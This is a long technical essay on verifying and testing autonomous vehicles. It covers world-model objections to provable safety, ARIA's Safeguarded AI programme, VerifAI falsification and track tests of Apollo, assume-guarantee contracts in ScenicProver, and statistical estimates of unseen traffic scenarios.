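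Under their definition, the world model should also include all potential future effects relevant to the specification, if possible as an over-approximation, but nobody can list all of these effects for a road.

### Has the problem only moved?

Andrew Dickson makes this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Like Smith, he argues that a proof covers only a model, and he expects that model to be a rough approximation, useful for a short time at best. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software for internal faults. This check provided no guarantee about the landing, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He also notes that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash, despite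 the money and attention these cars have received.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, also says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

Dickson's objection about DNA applies to some of the proposed guarantees but not others. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating an entire human body for years, and notes that in 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on his essay replies that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower guarantees, such as a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is a fair correction, because such a machine needs a list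 of forbidden sequences but no model of the body. However, Dickson's objection does apply to another system listed in the 2024 paper, which would keep the risk of harmful applications below a set bound for any given sequence.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex, and gave three answers. One is that the model can include doubt about itself. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and the verifier has proved the specification for n steps, the real system should satisfy it with probability at least

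(1 − ε)^n.

At ten steps per second and ε = 0.001, this falls to 37% after 100 seconds. Reaching 99% for an hour's driving requires a model that is wrong only about once in 100 hours. The formula is sound, but using it requires a value for ε, which is the rate of events that the model excludes.

They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. I find this the weakest of the three arguments. A safety proof needs accurate predictions for everything the system might do, while a plan needs them only for the path it takes. People may also be unable to check a model inside an AI. The argument also doesn't cover systems that can cause harm without a plan, such as a car that kills someone.

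Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and Smith made a similar point about how attempts at proof reveal errors, but the approaches do not all need the same beliefs. A million miles of test driving, to use the paper's own example, gives some evidence about mattresses even if nobody has thought of them, because they turn up on real roads. The tester has to assume that future roads will resemble past ones. A verifier has to assume that too, for any part of the model learned from data, and also that the model contains what matters.

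Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this in the practical part of their proposal. In their driving example, the car checks while driving whether the assumptions of its world model still hold. If they do not, a backup system takes over, with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The main attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, the British government's research agency. It originally aimed to win support for gatekeepers by showing that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said the programme had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary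 skills anyway.

By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new plan. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million intended for training specialised models has gone to tools for formal modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The tools are supposed to handle chance, free choice and continuous motion in one framework. But the first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate in the interview was a formally verified firewall for connections between infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

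A firewall's environment is much easier to model than a road. Everything that reaches the firewall over the network arrives as data in a known format, so its designers can model an attacker who may send any data, just as the kernel stubs let Windows return any answer. The power grid behind the firewall is still an open environment in many ways, and a proof about the firewall would not cover a technician who plugs in an infected laptop.

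Ammann expects AI to make proofs far easier to produce, and says that trust will then depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. In the example of the pedestrian at the kerb, a faster prover would return the same 14%, and someone would still have to find out whether there is a dog and whether 0.05 is the upper bound.

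## Searching for failures and checking the model on a test track

Engineers usually cannot prove that a car steered by a neural network meets its specification on a detailed simulated street, but they can run the simulation thousands of times and look for a crash. Falsification automates this by using a program to search a scenario for a run that violates the specification. The program needs only a simulator that accepts settings and returns a record of what happened, so it works even if nobody can analyse the software inside the car.

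VerifAI (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) is a toolkit that searches for failures by repeating four steps. It picks values for the open quantities in a scenario, such as the position of each car. It sends them to the simulator, which returns a trace, the record of the run over time. A monitor scores the trace against the specification, and VerifAI can use the score to choose the next values. It records failed runs in an error table with one row per run and one column per quantity, where an engineer can look for patterns.

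The search varies quantities such as the position and colour of a car, and the simulator renders the camera image from them. A scene with two cars takes perhaps ten numbers to describe, while its image takes millions, and most combinations of pixels don't form a recognisable scene.

### How close a run came to failing

A plain "pass" or "fail" gives the search little to go on, because nearly all runs pass. The monitor therefore computes a robustness value ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. If the specification is G (dist > 2.5 m), then

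ρ = min over t of (dist(t) − 2.5).

A run in which the car's closest approach is 6 metres scores 3.5, and one with a closest approach of 2 metres scores −0.5. In longer formulas, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, and G takes the lowest score over the whole run.

In the earlier formula G (v > 0 → d ≥ d_min), the "if … then" amounts to an "or", so

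ρ = min over t of max(−v(t), d(t) − d_min).

A car half a metre inside its margin scores −0.1 at 0.1 m/s and −0.5 at 10 m/s. The formula compares speed in metres per second with distance in metres, so switching the speed to kilometres per hour changes the first score to −0.36. The sign and the verdict stay the same, but the search may take a different direction.

### Random and guided search

VerifAI's simplest samplers choose settings without using the scores. One draws values at random, and another uses a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads evenly over the permitted range. Other samplers use earlier scores to choose new settings. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of settings, then shifts its sampling distribution towards those with the lowest ρ. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts ρ for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each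 prediction. It then tries a setting where the prediction is low or very uncertain.

Suppose that in three runs, a pedestrian steps out after 8, 10 and 12 seconds, and the runs score 3, 0.5 and 2 respectively. The cross-entropy method will draw most of its next batch from around 10 seconds. Bayesian optimisation might try 10.5 seconds, or 15 if it has no results near 15. Random sampling is as likely to try 8.1 seconds as 10.1.

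Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI's guided search to test a simulated car that had to get around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. The car stays in its lane until a neural network estimates that the cones are less than 15 metres away, and then changes lanes. VerifAI could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. Dreossi and colleagues report that the network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed into the vehicle. VerifAI could find this failure only because the vehicle's colour was one of the variables.

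Guidance helps most when ρ falls gradually as the settings get closer to a failure. If every setting scores 3 except for a narrow band that scores −1, a guided search can't use the scores outside the band to locate it, so it does no better than a random search.

Guided search also makes it hard to estimate a failure rate from a count of failures. In another VerifAI experiment, a neural network that balances a pole on a cart failed with 38 of 1,000 settings. Dreossi and colleagues describe these settings as randomly sampled in one place and as guided by the score in another. Random sampling would suggest that about 3.8% of all settings fail, but the true share could be much smaller if the search was guided towards failures.

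### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, because it tries only a finite number of settings and a failure may lie between them. If 0.1% of settings lead to a crash, 1,000 random runs miss all of them with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

Random sampling at least permits the calculation used earlier for randomly drawn sets of model parameters. If engineers draw n independent runs from a scenario program and the true failure probability is p, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. That chance drops below 5% when p exceeds

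1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.3%. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

The bound requires independent runs drawn from the program's distribution, so it doesn't apply to a guided search, where each setting depends on earlier results. The engineers should also choose n in advance. If they repair the software after a failure and continue testing, the earlier passes no longer count because they came from a different system.

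Most importantly, p is the failure probability in the model. If the program draws the pedestrian's starting time evenly between 7 and 15 seconds, p applies only to pedestrians who start that way, in a simulator whose brakes may work better than the real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeating simulations reduces sampling uncertainty but leaves systematic modelling errors in place. With enough runs, an engineer can make 3/n as small as desired without learning how well the real brakes work.

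### A hesitating pedestrian in Concord

Finding out whether failures in a simulator also happen in reality requires repeating them with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* at GoMentum Station, a test site with 19 miles of roads in Concord, California. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. For the simulations, they built a detailed digital copy of part of the site from lidar and camera scans.

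In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road in a straight line at 1 m/s, stops partway, and then walks on. A Scenic program drew three numbers at random, each evenly from its range:

- the delay before the pedestrian sets off, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance walked before stopping, from 4 to 7 metres
- the length of the pause, from 1 to 3 seconds.

The specification was G (dist > 2.5 m), with dist measured from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is 0.95 metres from its centre, so a pedestrian 1.5 metres from the side counts as a violation.

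VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, and 2% violated the specification. It drew the settings at random without using the scores, so the 2% estimates the failure probability under the program's distribution, give or take about one percentage point. The unsafe settings formed one main cluster and some scattered cases. Fremont and colleagues say a few hand-picked tests could not have revealed this pattern.

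The team then chose seven cases for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2). Three were marginal, meaning they passed but some neighbouring settings failed (M1 to M3). Two were safe and had only safe neighbours (S1 and S2). A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

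The table gives the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, in metres:

| Case | In simulation | On the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
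| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs that the simulation predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 that it predicted to be safe were safe. In the first run of F1, the car hit the dummy. It had braked at first, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still.

In the first run of M3, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulated distance was 5.85 metres, the second largest of the seven cases. The team had classed M3 as marginal because nearby settings failed. This was a better warning than the robustness value, which alone would have suggested a comfortable margin. Even S1, which was supposed to be robustly safe, once came within 0.29 metres of violating the specification.

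The team replayed the recorded data and hypothesized about what caused the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, because the software had switched back and forth between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In one run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run with the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The software was already an old version at the time of the tests, because newer versions did not run on the car's hardware.

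### How much 23 runs can show

Five of the eight simulated failures at GoMentum carried over to the track. That is 62.5%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 91%, so the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. For 14 out of 15, the interval runs from 68% to 99.8%.

The track results do give good evidence that the simulation was informative. If the simulated verdicts had been unrelated to what happened on the track, there would have been only a 0.9% chance that at least five of the six unsafe track runs were among the eight predicted failures. All these figures treat the 23 runs as independent, but the eight predicted failures come from only two cases, so the true uncertainty is larger.

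The simulation probably also saved a lot of track time. If 2% of randomly chosen cases were unsafe on the track too, 23 random runs would have produced about half an unsafe run on average, and the team found six. But nobody measured the failure rate of random cases on the track. The team also left out simulated failures with long starting delays because the equipment could not easily reproduce them.

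All 1,294 simulations and all 23 track runs contained one car and one pedestrian. The tests varied three numbers, but not the set of agents, the pedestrian's path, or the pedestrian's walking speed. They can't show how Apollo would have handled a second pedestrian overtaking the first, even if the simulator had matched the track perfectly.

### How far apart the trajectories were

Part of the difference between simulation and track came from the hand-operated trigger. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with good position data, worked out the actual delays and distances, and re-simulated each run five times with those values.

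They compared the car's paths in two ways. The Skorokhod distance measures the worst deviation between two runs in space or time, so a path scores 1 if it is 1 metre off at a single point or 1 second late throughout. Dynamic time warping gives an average deviation over the whole path. The worst deviation between track and simulation ranged from 5.05 to 10.88 (in metres or seconds), and the average ranged from 0.90 to 1.39.

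An engineer with a guaranteed upper limit on the Skorokhod distance could transfer a proof from the simulator to the road by adding that limit to the safety margin. The deviations here are too large for this to work. Even the smallest, 5.05, would require a simulated distance of more than 7.5 metres before any allowance for timing, and none of the seven cases reached 6 metres. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to produce qualitatively similar runs but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

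The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulated car also had to start from a slightly different place, because Apollo would not start driving from the real starting position. Other possible causes are the real car's computer, which differed from the one used for simulation, and the simulated lidar, which may have returned fewer points.

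Repeated simulations of the same run also differed, by up to 3.67 at the worst point. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A case that passes once may therefore fail when repeated with identical settings.

### Comparisons since 2020

Few later studies allow the same kind of count. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. All but 13 report some evaluation, usually of intermediate quantities such as how well a detector recognises cars in simulated images. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report pass/fail or disengagement rates. Making an image look more realistic does not always change what the car does, and a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail if the car brakes at the last moment.

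Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that run each test both in simulation and in reality and publish all four combinations of pass and fail. They distinguish false alarms, where a test fails only in simulation and wastes engineers' time, from false confidence, where a test passes in simulation but fails in reality. By these definitions, the GoMentum experiment had three false alarms and one case of false confidence. The number that matters for safety is the share of real failures that simulation misses, which here was one of only six unsafe runs on the track.

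Developers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) described similar difficulties. They mentioned reflections and materials that simulators reproduce badly, and neural networks that behave differently after being converted to run on the car's smaller computer. They also said that simplified simulations may leave out objects that turn out to matter in operation.

Track tests have become more ambitious, but their results are not necessarily easier to compare with simulation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware thoroughly in simulation, then ran track tests with a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ at Mcity in Michigan. With limited resources, the researchers aimed to show that their procedure works on a real track and did not try to measure how often simulation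 and track results agree.

How well a simulation matches a real car can depend on the quantity measured. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares real stunts, such as turning a car around at speed, with 98 simulated runs. The real car peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s. Measures of geometry, such as the shape of the turn, carried over directly. The car's rate of rotation carried over only after the researchers divided it by speed, because on a given curve it grows in proportion to speed and is 2.3 times as high at 12.8 m/s as at 5.6 m/s. The simulated car also received strong sideways jolts while its body barely rolled, which suggests that the simulated suspension was too stiff.

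Running a test in several simulators can filter out some false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid if it occurs in all three simulators used, and otherwise attributes it to the simulator. This helps when the simulators have different faults. If all three leave out the slope of the road, they can all produce the same wrong result.

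### Using simulation to stretch real tests

Engineers can also combine many simulated runs with a few real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, propose a method for estimating the average of some quantity F in the real world, for example the shortest time to collision in each drive. They run n situations both in reality and in simulation, and a further k situations only in simulation. If G is the simulated value, the estimate is

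mean of (F − βG) over the n pairs + mean of βG over the k extra runs,

where β is a weight calculated from the data. The extra runs give a precise simulated average, and the pairs correct it for the difference between simulation and reality. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − r² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F),

where r is the correlation between real and simulated values. If r is 0.8 and k is very large, 36 real tests give as precise an answer as 100 would without simulation. If r is zero, the simulations contribute nothing, but with the right β they do no harm either.

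For the 23 track runs at GoMentum, the correlation between simulated and measured minimum distance works out at about 0.5, so even unlimited simulation would reduce the number of real tests needed by only about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the method requires randomly drawn cases, and the team chose its seven for their interest. Luo and colleagues limit their claim to averages and say that rare extreme values and known failure modes need separate tests.

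### Contracts for the parts of a system

Much simulation time goes into questions that could be settled by argument. If a supplier guarantees a sensor's accuracy in dry weather, a car maker may not need thousands of simulations in those conditions to confirm it. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such guarantees with proofs and simulations, and tracks which evidence supports which conclusion.

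The tool divides a system into components and gives each an assume-guarantee contract, which is a pair of formulas. A describes what the component may assume, and G describes what it guarantees when A holds (G here is a formula, not the "globally" operator). A run satisfies the contract if A → G is true of it, so a run in which the assumption fails counts as a success, as with the operational design domain.

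In the first case study, a car must brake automatically so that it always stays more than 5 metres behind the car in front. Three contracts divide up the work:

- Perception reports the distance to the car in front to within 0.1 metres.
- The controller commands full braking whenever the reported distance is too short.
- Full braking slows the car by a set amount in each time step.

Evidence for a contract can take three forms. A user can prove the contract in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. The tool can test it in simulation, counting passes to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. Or the user can assume it with a stated probability, for example because a supplier guarantees it. Each bound has a confidence level. At 99.9%, the procedure would produce a correct bound in at least 999 of 1,000 repetitions.

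Suppose one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂. The combination can fail only if one of them does, so the failure probability is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), and both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This is true even if the two failures tend to happen together. The confidence levels multiply if the two pieces of evidence are independent. The overall confidence therefore falls as components are added, and ten contracts at 99% each give only about 90% for the whole.

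Another rule saves simulation time. The car has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of their three readings. In the case study, the radar's guarantee applies if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's applies if there is no rain or snow. When both apply, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth. The median lies between any two of the readings, so it is also within 0.1 metres. Both guarantees apply in 35% of the scenes in the scenario. Width and weather are fixed when a scene begins, so the tool can recognise such a scene and count it as a pass without simulating it.

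### Two case studies and a puzzle

The table compares simulating every scene with using contracts, after eight hours of simulation each:

| | Braking system | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes covered by guarantees | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound, every scene simulated | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Lower bound, with contracts | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the braking system, both columns of evidence rely on the assumption that the brakes perform as specified with probability 99%. The simulations tested only the perception system, so the table doesn't quite compare contracts with testing the whole car. With contracts, the perception bound was 95.59%, and 95.59 + 99 − 100 gives the 94.59% in the table. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes with contracts gave a better bound than eight hours of simulating everything.

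The run counts in their appendix make this result harder to interpret. Both analyses sampled the same scenario, so the perception system should have done about equally well in each. Simulating every scene produced 3,374 passes and 220 failures, a pass rate of 93.9%. The analysis with contracts simulated only the uncovered scenes, which produced 3,446 passes and 197 failures. It counted the covered scenes as passes, for an overall pass rate of 96.4%. With so many runs, the 2.5-point gap is far too large to be chance, and it accounts for most of the 3-point improvement.

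One possible explanation is that the simulated perception system sometimes failed in scenes where the guarantees should have applied. If so, the higher bound would rest on an assumption that was false even in the simulator. The published counts aren't enough to tell whether this happened. If the pass rates had been equal, the contracts would have raised the bound by only a fraction of a point.

The second case study, a simulated drone flying along a wall in the wind, does not have this problem. The drone has to stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the ground, but move closer whenever it is far enough away. It combines satellite positioning with a camera-based estimate, each reliable only in certain conditions. The drone passed every simulated run in both analyses. With 1,752 runs and no failure, the failure probability is below 6.9/1,752, or 0.39%, at 99.9% confidence, which gives the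 99.61% in the table. When contracts are used, the 1,738 simulated passes and 1,980 scenes covered by guarantees count as 3,718 passes, which lowers the limit to 0.19%.

Writing the proofs may soon be easy. The braking proofs took significant time to write by hand, but an AI tool, Claude Code, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements that need proof, and Lean checks the proofs, so they would catch a mistake by the AI. However, neither program checks whether a supplier's guarantee is true.

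The contracts also restrict the other traffic. The braking example assumes that the car in front drives at no more than 5.4 m/s (19 km/h) and never slows down faster than the test car can. If the car in front hits a wall and stops instantly, the assumption fails and the run counts as a success. The drone's safety condition mentions only the wall and the ground, so flying into a cable would not violate it. Vin and colleagues state that their test results are sound for the simulated system, and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

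## Estimating what the model leaves out

A drone can pass every simulated test and still be unsafe near a cable if the environment model has no cables. Nobody can list everything a model lacks, but engineers who test automated vehicles can use recordings of real traffic to estimate how often a vehicle will meet something the model leaves out. They use some of the same mathematics that ecologists use to estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet seen.

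The engineers cut the recordings into short scenes and sort them into categories, such as "a car cuts in ahead". The list of categories is called the scenario catalogue.

### Gaps in the sample and gaps in the catalogue

Coverage is poor if the recordings contain few examples of a known category, while the catalogue is incomplete if the road contains categories that nobody has defined. A program can measure coverage by counting the examples of each category on the existing list, but completeness has to be estimated.

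In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose measures for recorded traffic that are relevant to both. They use "completeness" more narrowly, for whether details such as a vehicle's path are missing from the data. They tried the measures on highD, a public set of drone recordings that covers more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They looked for 10 scenario categories and found over 200,000 examples, which they labelled with tags such as "truck" or "changing lane left".

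Let N(L, C) be the number of examples of category C that carry tag L. If the engineers want n examples of every combination, the coverage is

average over all pairs (L, C) of min(n, N(L, C)) / n.

For n = 10, the measure was 100%, because each of the 18 tags appeared at least 10 times in every category. The measure can't detect a mattress on the road, because there is no tag for mattresses.

Another measure, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, comes closer to finding missing categories. In highD it was about 75%. In the other quarter, no vehicle matched any of the 10 descriptions, often because there was no vehicle nearby. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%. But de Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also give 100% while leaving out what the other vehicles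 did.

### Waiting for one missing category

Suppose that a category missing from the catalogue makes up a share p of all scenes. The chance that n independent scenes all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

For p = 1 in 10,000 and n = 30,000, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. It is the same calculation as the 3/n bound for simulated runs, applied to real scenes.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turn this idea into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many football stickers someone has to buy to complete an album. They take the known categories with their frequencies, add one hypothetical category with probability p_new, and scale down the others so that everything adds up to 1. A program draws categories at random until each has appeared, and repeats this many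 times. The table gives the number of draws that was enough in 95% of repetitions:

| Known categories | Rarest known category | p_new = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (motorway) | 2.5% | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45 (motorway) | 0.3% | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6 (city) | 0.19% | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30 (city) | 0.01% | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

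If engineers have recorded more scenarios than this number without finding a new category, they can stop recording. Only the list of six categories comes from real driving data, and Hauer and colleagues made up the other three lists.

Most of the numbers are close to 3/p_new, because the common categories all turn up during the wait for the rare one. The last row differs because half of its 30 known categories are also very rare, and the program has to wait for those too. That extra wait is irrelevant to whether something is missing, since the engineers have already seen those categories. The simple formula 3/p_new excludes it and gives about 3,000 scenes in every row when p_new is 1 in 1,000.

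The rule also covers only one missing category at a time. If ten are missing, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one never appears in 30,000 scenes is about 40%. Someone also has to choose p_new in advance, which Hauer and colleagues admit is difficult.

### Counting the categories seen once

The Good–Turing estimate needs no such choice. Alan Turing devised it, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It gives the total share of scenes that belong to unseen categories, however many there are.

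Take one scene out of the recordings and look for its category among the rest. If the category isn't there, the scene would have been new to anyone who had only the other recordings. This happens exactly when the category occurs once in the whole set. The share of such scenes therefore estimates the chance that the next scene will be new:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once.

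This follows from the algebra. If category i has probability p_i, the expected number of categories seen once in n scenes is Σ n · p_i · (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected unseen share after n − 1 scenes. The expected share after n scenes is almost the same.

If 40 categories each occur exactly once in 10,000 scenes, the estimate is 0.4%, or one scene with a new category in every 250. The count could easily have been 30 or 50 by chance, so the true share may well be 0.3% or 0.5%. With 200 scenes and two such categories, the estimate is 1%, and one more category seen once would raise it to 1.5%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) proposes a measure of this sensitivity, based on the categories seen once, to warn engineers when a small sample makes the estimate unreliable.

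### A thousand things that hardly ever happen

Two roads can have the same share of unusual scenes and differ greatly in how quickly engineers learn about them. Suppose that unusual events make up 0.1% of scenes on both. On one road there are 10 kinds of event, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. On the other there are 1,000 kinds, each with a probability of one in a million. After 100,000 scenes, the expected results are:

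| | 10 kinds | 1,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual events recorded | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | 90 |
| Kinds never seen | almost certainly none | 905 |
| Share of scenes that belong to unseen kinds | almost zero | 0.09% |

On the second road, each kind remains unseen with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%. This is a heavy tail, in which many very rare events are together common enough to matter. Even if the engineers fix the software for every kind they have met, about nine tenths of the unusual events will still be of unseen kinds. After a million scenes, about 37% of the kinds remain unseen.

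For the second road, the Good–Turing estimate is 90 / 100,000, or 0.09%, which is the right share. But it doesn't identify any of the 905 missing kinds, so the engineers still don't know what to fix. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the hazardous unknown scenarios may cost more than a developer can afford.

### Unknown and hazardous

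Many unusual scenes are harmless. The standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, therefore asks about danger as well as novelty. Its title is *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, or SOTIF, and it concerns harm that a vehicle causes in certain surroundings even though none of its parts has broken. It sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with invented examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
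|---|---|---|
| Known | a car ahead brakes, and the automated car stops in time | low sun blinds the camera, as tests have shown |
| Unknown | a balloon drifts across the road, and the automated car happens to slow down | a ladder sticks out of a van, and the automated car drives into it |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the vehicle, since another car might detect the ladder. Engineers reduce the number of unknown scenarios by discovering them, and the number of hazardous ones by improving the vehicle. Before release, the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario has to be "sufficiently small".

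In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) note that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure the size of the hazardous areas. The Good–Turing estimate covers the whole bottom row, not only the hazardous part. A team could roughly estimate that part by replaying the 40 scenes whose categories occurred once, since each was new relative to all the others, with software that engineers had developed without them. If the car handles all 40 safely, the 3/n bound puts its failure rate in such scenes below 7.5%. Unknown hazardous scenes would then make up less than about 0.03% of traffic (7.5% of 0.4%), or one scene in 3,300.

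Birkemeyer and colleagues also examined whether existing methods for generating scenarios meet the standard's requirements. They kept 159 relevant articles from 892 search results. The largest group of methods derives scenarios from recorded traffic. Others search for settings that make a particular system fail, combine building blocks systematically, or rely on experts. Very few choose values at random.

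None of the automated methods covered everything that is probably relevant on a real road. The missing elements included gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. Temporary changes such as roadworks received less attention than most other parts of a scene. Birkemeyer and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't meet the standard, which requires a method to represent the whole operating domain and also concentrate on hazardous scenarios. Searching for failures concentrates on hazardous scenarios but explores the domain poorly, while systematic combination does the reverse, so they recommend using the methods together.

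Birkemeyer and colleagues listed the missing elements from their own knowledge, so the list shows that the generators are incomplete but not by how much. They also count a scenario as unknown if it doesn't come from recordings, databases or experts. By that definition, a generator can produce an "unknown" scenario just by choosing untried values for variables that someone has already listed.

### Scenes from the same drive, and from last year

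Both estimates assume that scenes are independent, but scenes from one drive share the weather, the road and the time of day. Suppose 30,000 scenes come from 300 drives of 100 scenes each, and that flooding occurs on one drive in 1,000 and affects 10 scenes of that drive. On average, 1 scene in 10,000 is then flooded, so the formula gives a 5% chance of missing flooding altogether. But only the 300 drives are independent, so the real chance is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%.

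The Good–Turing estimate also goes wrong here, because a flood that turns up appears in ten scenes at once and so never counts as a category seen once. Engineers can avoid this by counting drives instead of scenes. If 12 categories each occurred on only one of the 300 drives, the next drive will bring 12/300, or 0.04, new categories on average, which is about one new category in 25 drives. The drives must still come from everywhere the vehicle will operate because, as Hauer and colleagues remark, more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

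The calculations also assume that future traffic will be like the recorded traffic. In October 2020, Marko and colleagues gave the example of pedestrians wearing face masks during the pandemic, a change that could force developers to retrain their perception software. An estimate from 2019 recordings might have correctly put the unseen share for that year close to zero, but it would have been wrong a few months later.

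Engineers can test for changes in traffic by building the catalogue without the latest month of recordings and then measuring what share of that month's scenes fit no category. If they estimated 0.4% and the share is 1.2%, the traffic has changed or the earlier scenes were not independent.

### The same recordings in finer categories

The estimates also depend on how finely the engineers divide up the road. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) let a neural network form the categories. It reduces each three-second scene from highD, with up to nine vehicles, to one of a fixed number of codes, and scenes with the same code form a category. Roßberg and colleagues trained three versions on 9,841 scenes, which ended up using 64, 128 and 253 categories. They then applied the coupon-collector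 method, again at 95%:

| Categories | p_new = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Roßberg and colleagues call these figures approximate because they had to limit the number of simulated draws. When p_new is 1 in 1,000, going from 64 to 253 categories raises the number of scenes required more than ninefold. They say this contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of categories hardly mattered.

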